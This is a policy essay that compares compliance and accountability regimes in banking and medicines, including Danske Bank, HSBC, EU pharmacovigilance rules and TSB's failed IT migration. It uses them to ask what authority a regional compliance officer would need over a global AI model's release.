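Compliance officers who favour local control usually argue on practical grounds that a local officer speaks the language, knows which companies have a bad reputation, and can meet the regulator the same afternoon. The Danske Bank case gives this argument some support, since the person who finally got headquarters to act worked at the branch. It also shows the argument's weakness, because the branch's managers had the same local knowledge and used it to reassure headquarters in Copenhagen.

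There is better evidence that information has less influence when it has to pass up a hierarchy. Liberti and Mian (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, studied loan applications at a multinational bank in Argentina. When the person approving a loan ranked further above the person who had assessed the borrower, the decision depended less on the assessor's subjective judgement and more on hard figures. Early warnings about misconduct are often hunches, which a senior manager may be right to distrust when they come from somebody she has never met. A local officer with the power to act on a hunch doesn't have to quantify it first.

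Local scrutiny from outside the company also seems to matter. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter found that penalties at nearby facilities rose by about 15% after a local newspaper closed. The study concerns reporters rather than compliance staff, so it supports local officers only indirectly, but it suggests that people near a site notice things that headquarters and national regulators miss.

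None of these studies compares companies whose compliance officers report to local managers with companies whose officers report to headquarters. That comparison would be the most useful, but it would be hard to do well because companies tend to centralise after a scandal. A simple comparison might therefore show more past misconduct at the centralised companies, even if centralising had helped.

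### When headquarters makes the risky decision

The obvious lesson from the banks, that headquarters should control its affiliates more tightly, doesn't apply well to a global AI model. Local staff in Mexico and Estonia took risks that headquarters failed to stop, whereas with a global model headquarters takes the risk, and the local officer may be the one who sees a problem and can't get anybody to listen.

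HSBC's reform freed a compliance officer in Mexico from the managers whose business she was checking by having her report to London. But if an AI company copied the reform, its officer in Dublin would report to a compliance chief in San Francisco, who might in turn report to the executive who wants to launch the model. She would be closer to the people with power and more dependent on them. The principle behind the reform still holds. A compliance officer should answer to someone who doesn't profit from the risk she is checking, which in an AI company probably means a board committee or someone outside the company.

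The 23.4% figure doesn't apply to model launches either. It measures what happens at a facility when headquarters gets easier to reach, and a model launch doesn't happen at a facility. The figure therefore isn't evidence that flying Dublin staff to San Francisco makes releases safer, though the trips may well be worth making for other reasons.

Liberti and Mian's result fits the AI case better because it concerns information passed up to a distant decision-maker. A regional officer who reports that users in Warsaw seem to be getting around a safeguard should expect headquarters to discount the report until she has a failure rate, so she would do well to collect one. Headquarters could also agree to look into a set number of such reports each year without requiring figures first.

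Long reporting lines are a problem in either direction. Danske's line from the Estonian branch to the top had three stages in 2007 and five by April 2014. If a warning had an 80% chance of getting through each stage, a figure made up for illustration, it would have a 51% chance of getting through three stages and a 33% chance of getting through five. An urgent warning might do better in practice, but Danske's experience suggests that managers pass on reassurance more readily than doubt, since few mind reporting good news.

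An AI company could also repeat HSBC's failure to tell New York about Mexico. Suppose its Dublin office finds a flaw in a model's safeguards and reports it to headquarters, which classes it as minor. The London and Tokyo offices may be answering regulators' questions about the same safeguards without knowing about the flaw. A shared register of concerns, open to every regional office, would fix this at little expense. It might also encourage officers to leave objections to each other, so one officer's entry should not relieve the others of the duty to object.

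The board of an AI company may have about as little direct view of its research team as Danske's board had of its Estonian branch, even if the team works in the same building. The research team produces the company's most valuable product, works with systems that few directors understand, and writes much of the evidence the directors rely on. The lessons about profitable units and comforting reports therefore apply directly to boards, although they don't give a regional officer any more power.

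Some misconduct at AI companies will also be local. For example, a regional sales office might promise a customer weaker safeguards than company policy allows. Tighter central control is the right response in such cases, for the same reasons as at HSBC.

The regional officer most resembles the staff in Danske's legal department in Copenhagen, who vouched to their own regulator for work done by people in another country, in a system they couldn't inspect. An officer in Dublin is in the same position when the AI Office asks her about a model's safety tests, and her most natural reply is to forward what headquarters in San Francisco has told her. Danske's staff did that in 2012 and 2013, and nobody checked whether the branch's answers were true. The outside auditors needed four days on site, with access to the files and to the people who had written them. The Dublin officer would need similar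 access to the test results to add anything to headquarters' answer.

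## Medicines and UK banking: local officers tied to global decisions

European medicines law gives a local safety officer much of the access the officer in Dublin would need. British banking law relies more on penalties, and a regulator can fine senior managers personally for failing to look after the part of the bank they run. Both laws apply to companies that may make their biggest decisions abroad, but neither guarantees that the local officer can overrule headquarters.

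### The safety officer for medicines

Pharmacovigilance means monitoring a medicine for harm, including after it goes on sale. Clinical trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects, so companies keep collecting reports from doctors and patients. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company authorised to sell a medicine in the EU must always have a qualified person for this work. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety monitoring system. The company gives the person's name and contact details to the authorities.

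The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices*, released for consultation in 2012, states that regulators must be able to reach the officer or her back-up at any hour. Each safety system has only one such officer, although she may serve several companies. National authorities can also ask for a local contact person, who reports to her on safety matters. A company might therefore have contacts in a dozen countries but only one person who has to combine their reports. This is the kind of coordination that the volunteer's dilemma calls for, because she can't assume that a colleague is combining them.

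The company has to make sure that the officer in Europe receives all relevant safety information and can get anything else she considers relevant. This includes new safety concerns, finished and unfinished trials that the company knows of, and information from its business partners. The draft doesn't specifically mention data from other continents, but it sets no territorial limit. If a patient in a Brazilian trial has liver failure, the officer should be able to see the report.

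She also needs to know how the company handles such reports. Every company describes its safety system in a master file. The chapter of Implementing Regulation 520/2012 headed *Pharmacovigilance system master file* requires the company to keep this file in the EU, either where it does its main safety work or where she works, and to give her permanent access. The file must describe her responsibilities in a way that shows she has enough authority.

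The regulation defines "enough" only loosely, as sufficient authority to influence the company's safety work and the quality system behind it. The European Medicines Agency's draft turns this into more specific powers. The officer should be able to:

- change the safety system, and control the master file
- trigger an audit, and see the plan for correcting whatever the auditors find
- take part in reviewing and signing off plans for safety studies of medicines already on sale
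- hear early about a planned acquisition, and request changes to the contract terms on safety data

Her authority over the medicine itself is much weaker. She gives "input" into plans for managing its risks and into regulatory action, such as an urgent restriction or a warning to doctors, but she can't withdraw it alone. The European Commission can suspend or revoke the authorisation of a medicine it authorised for the whole EU, and national authorities can do the same for medicines they authorised. In an emergency, a national authority can also suspend the use of an EU-authorised medicine on its own territory. The company remains ultimately responsible for monitoring safety, even if it hires an outside firm to supply the officer.

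The officer's best source of influence is probably her duty to keep regulators informed. She must make sure they get full and prompt answers, and give them any other information that bears on a medicine's benefits and risks. Unlike Article 54's representative, who reports a breach by resigning, she can report a worrying result and stay in her post.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a migraine medicine worldwide. Its Tokyo office receives six reports of liver failure from Brazil and decides they are a coincidence. The company's officer in Lisbon disagrees. She can ask for the full reports, trigger an audit of how the Tokyo office assessed them, and share her doubts with the European Medicines Agency. She can't stop a pharmacy in Porto from selling the medicine, but the authorities can if she convinces them. Even then, the company could keep selling it in Brazil.

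That regional stop would protect patients in Portugal quite well, because a pill taken in Brazil can't harm them the way a Grok image made abroad could.

The officer's influence is hard to judge. A medicine must also pass trials and be authorised before it goes on sale, so a good safety record isn't evidence that she had much influence. A company could also describe her as having broad authority in the master file and then ignore her. The draft partly addresses this by asking companies to keep records that let others trace how they investigated a safety concern, how long that took, and how and when they made decisions. An inspector could use those records to see whether staff in Tokyo changed their minds after hearing from the officer in Lisbon.

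The rules are also changing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended the 2012 regulation. According to the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, most of the amendments took effect on 12 February 2026. A broader reform of EU medicines law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period until 2028.

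Britain has looser rules on where the officer lives. The British government's *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance* lets the officer live and work anywhere in the UK or the European Economic Area, but the company must make the master file available on request. It seems sensible to put access to the file ahead of where the officer lives, because an inspector can telephone an officer abroad but can't do much without the documents.

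### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain's regime for senior bank managers took effect on 7 March 2016. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities setting out the parts of the bank he or she answers for. The bank also keeps a map showing how its executives divide the work. If something goes wrong, the regulator can start from these documents and has less need to reconstruct who was in charge of what.

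A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the bank complies with the rules. The duty covers the manager's conduct, so a bad outcome alone shouldn't be enough for a fine. The regulator asks whether the manager acted within the range of reasonable responses for someone in that position.

The regime also has a Group Entity Senior Manager function, which requires UK approval for an executive of the parent company. HSBC's reforms changed whom its compliance officers reported to, whereas this function gives a British regulator a named person higher up in the group, who may work in another country. The AI Act has no equivalent, and the Commission can fine only the company.

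### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015. Sabadell wanted to move TSB onto a version of its own platform by the end of 2017, and argued for the takeover partly on the savings it expected from the move.

The fullest account of what the responsible manager did is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. The PRA supervises the safety and soundness of British banks. Abarca had been a senior executive at Sabadell and had run its computing subsidiary, SABIS Spain. He started designing the migration while he was still there, and TSB hired him in October 2015 to help lead it. TSB then engaged SABIS, made up of SABIS Spain and a new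 British company, to build and run the new platform.

On paper, Abarca was clearly accountable for the migration. His statement of responsibilities made him responsible for designing and managing it. He also managed the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank.

SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, with whom TSB had no contracts. In October 2017 a report to TSB's board warned that the bank still couldn't see all the risks in SABIS's service. TSB had moved a few services early, including cash machines and the mobile app, and all had problems. The bank postponed the main migration, originally planned for November 2017, but the new plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018 TSB's risk team warned that an April date would probably mean departing from three of the principles meant to keep the migration safe.

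The last three weeks went as follows.

| Date in April 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 April | SABIS asked four critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready |
| 5 April | SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable with the platform, although some tests were unfinished and one supplier had not replied |
| 10 April | The last supplier replied. TSB's board met the same day to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds |
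| 17 April | SABIS finished the remaining tests. Abarca signed a statement that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation could be relied upon |
| 18 April | The board considered a 972-page memo recommending that TSB go ahead |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrated |

The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did technology in the branches. TSB had no practical way to return to Lloyds' systems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the bank paid £32.7 million in redress. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how banks treat their customers, fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022.

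The PRA fined Abarca himself in April 2023, almost five years after the migration. It found that he had not made sure TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. According to the Bank of England's summary, he also did not sufficiently consider whether to investigate further before reassuring the board.

The letter from SABIS was central to the case. The Prudential Regulation Authority described it as partly a statement of good intention or expectation. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. Abarca knew that some work was unfinished, but he didn't ask SABIS for an updated letter or check whether it had critically assessed what its suppliers said. The board never received the letter in its papers, only one paragraph from Abarca.

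The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of his annual income of about £777,000. He settled early and paid £81,620, a little over five weeks' income. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

### An owner, or someone to blame?

Abarca seems to have had real control over the assurance about SABIS, though he was not the only one who controlled the decision to migrate. The notice describes him as instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, which is good evidence that he could get a delay when he wanted one. He could also have asked for a second letter or shown the board the first one, and would hardly have needed Sabadell's permission to do either. The PRA therefore punished him for things within his control, which is close to Thompson's advice to describe a person's failure narrowly.

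But many other people took part. TSB's board had ultimate oversight, and one of its committees had authority to approve the start of the migration. Other executives attested that their departments were ready, and the risk and audit teams gave opinions. External consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The board had known for six months about the poor view of SABIS's suppliers, so its members could also have asked to see what SABIS had written.

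The notice imposes no penalty on anyone at Sabadell or SABIS, which looks like a gap because Sabadell drew up the original timetable and SABIS vouched for the platform. A Group Entity Senior Manager would be the natural person to question about such a timetable. But the PRA's criticism of TSB does not depend on who set the date. TSB relied too much on SABIS because they belonged to the same group, although the rules required it to check a sister company as carefully as an outside supplier.

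A regional officer at an AI company who vouches for headquarters' tests probably has much less power than Abarca, who led the project on TSB's side, had his own department and sat on the bank's main executive committee. Suppose the AI Office could personally fine an officer in Dublin for passing on a wrong safety report from San Francisco. This would be fair if she could have inspected the tests and refused to sign, and if her refusal could have affected the launch. Otherwise, she would be accountable without power, and the company would in effect be employing her to take the blame.

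Such a job could make releases less safe. Headquarters might take less care if it expected the regulator to hold only the Dublin officer responsible, and cautious people would turn the job down. The company might then hire somebody who signs whatever headquarters sends, perhaps in return for higher pay and insurance against legal costs.

### Whether personal liability changes behaviour

The enforcement figures don't show whether the British regime makes managers more careful. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, an article on the TSB case by the law firm Macfarlanes, cites data from the Financial Conduct Authority. On 27 April 2022, six years after the regime began, the authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people covered by the regime. Macfarlanes expected more fines within one to two years.

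Some of these investigations may end without a penalty. Even a complete count of fines would be ambiguous, because a low number might mean that managers had become careful or that regulators found cases hard to prove. A more informative measure would be how often senior managers delay a project or send a report back for more evidence, compared with before 2016. Abarca helped delay a migration under the regime, but he might have done the same without it.

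Deterrence also depends on what managers expect to lose. The PRA decided it didn't need to raise Abarca's fine to deter others. A fine of five weeks' income, imposed five years later, seems a weak deterrent for a manager whose large bonus depends on a launch. But a public notice with his name on it may well have harmed Abarca more than the fine did.

Critics often say that personal liability makes managers produce paperwork to protect themselves. TSB had a lot of paperwork. The executives' statements of readiness were identical apart from Abarca's paragraph on SABIS, and the evidence behind them filled a virtual data room. The letter from SABIS was in that room, but it didn't help the board. This doesn't prove that fear of liability led to the paperwork, since any bank moving millions of accounts would write a lot down.

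The PRA wanted Abarca to challenge what SABIS told him, and it pointed out that a well-drafted contract is no substitute for actual supervision. But the PRA also repeatedly faulted him in its notice for not getting *formal* reassurance or *formally* reassessing SABIS, so an anxious manager could conclude that the safest course is to collect two letters next time. A second letter would have helped only if somebody at SABIS had been willing to write that the platform wasn't ready.

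One way to tell useful paperwork from defensive paperwork is to ask whether it would have read differently if the system had been unsafe. Test results usually would have, but Abarca's paragraph probably wouldn't, because it mostly repeated what SABIS expected to happen.

### What each design would need for a global model

Neither regime covers AI models, so everything in this part is inferred from how the two regimes work. The table shows what each regime would need before a regional officer could affect a model's worldwide release.

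| What the officer needs | Following the medicines design | Following the banking design |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evaluation results | All results and incident reports, from every country, with a right to order a new test | A statement of responsibilities listing the results she must check herself before she signs |
| A route to the decision owner | A written reply from the executive who approves the release, with a copy to the AI Office | An executive at headquarters who is also personally answerable to the regional regulator |
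| A stop of stated reach | A short hold on release in the region, which the medicines officer herself doesn't have | No release in the region without her signature |

Access would have to include failed and unfinished tests. In the earlier example of safeguards that fail in Polish, headquarters might summarize the results only as an average across 40 languages. If the safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests in 39 languages and 20% in Polish, the average is still about 97%, and an officer who can see only that figure has no reason to object.

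The route matters most for this kind of flaw, because the officer's regional hold would only delay the problem. The named executive would have to decide in writing whether to launch in the rest of the world. If the launch went ahead, a regulator would later know whom to ask and what the executive had been told.

A hold would also delay some sound releases. If a company makes 20 releases a year and the officer wrongly holds 5% of them for up to five working days, Europeans would wait at most an extra week for one release a year. Most companies could accept this delay. An unlimited veto would be harder to defend, because one mistaken officer could keep a good model out of Europe indefinitely.

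The medicines design looks better suited to problems that emerge gradually after release, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice in one language. As reports accumulated, one officer with access to all of them could notice the pattern. Without the hold and a deadline for the reply, the design would be of little use in the two days before a launch. The banking design applies more naturally to the launch itself, since somebody has to sign. But it should cover the executive in San Francisco before the officer in Dublin, or the person with less power will pay the fines.

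Extending it to San Francisco would probably take a new law. A bank needs a regulator's permission to operate in Britain, so the regulator can refuse permission if the parent company won't put forward an executive. Developers of general-purpose models need no such permission from the EU. The EU could require permission to sell the most capable models in Europe, though some companies might then launch there later, or not at all.
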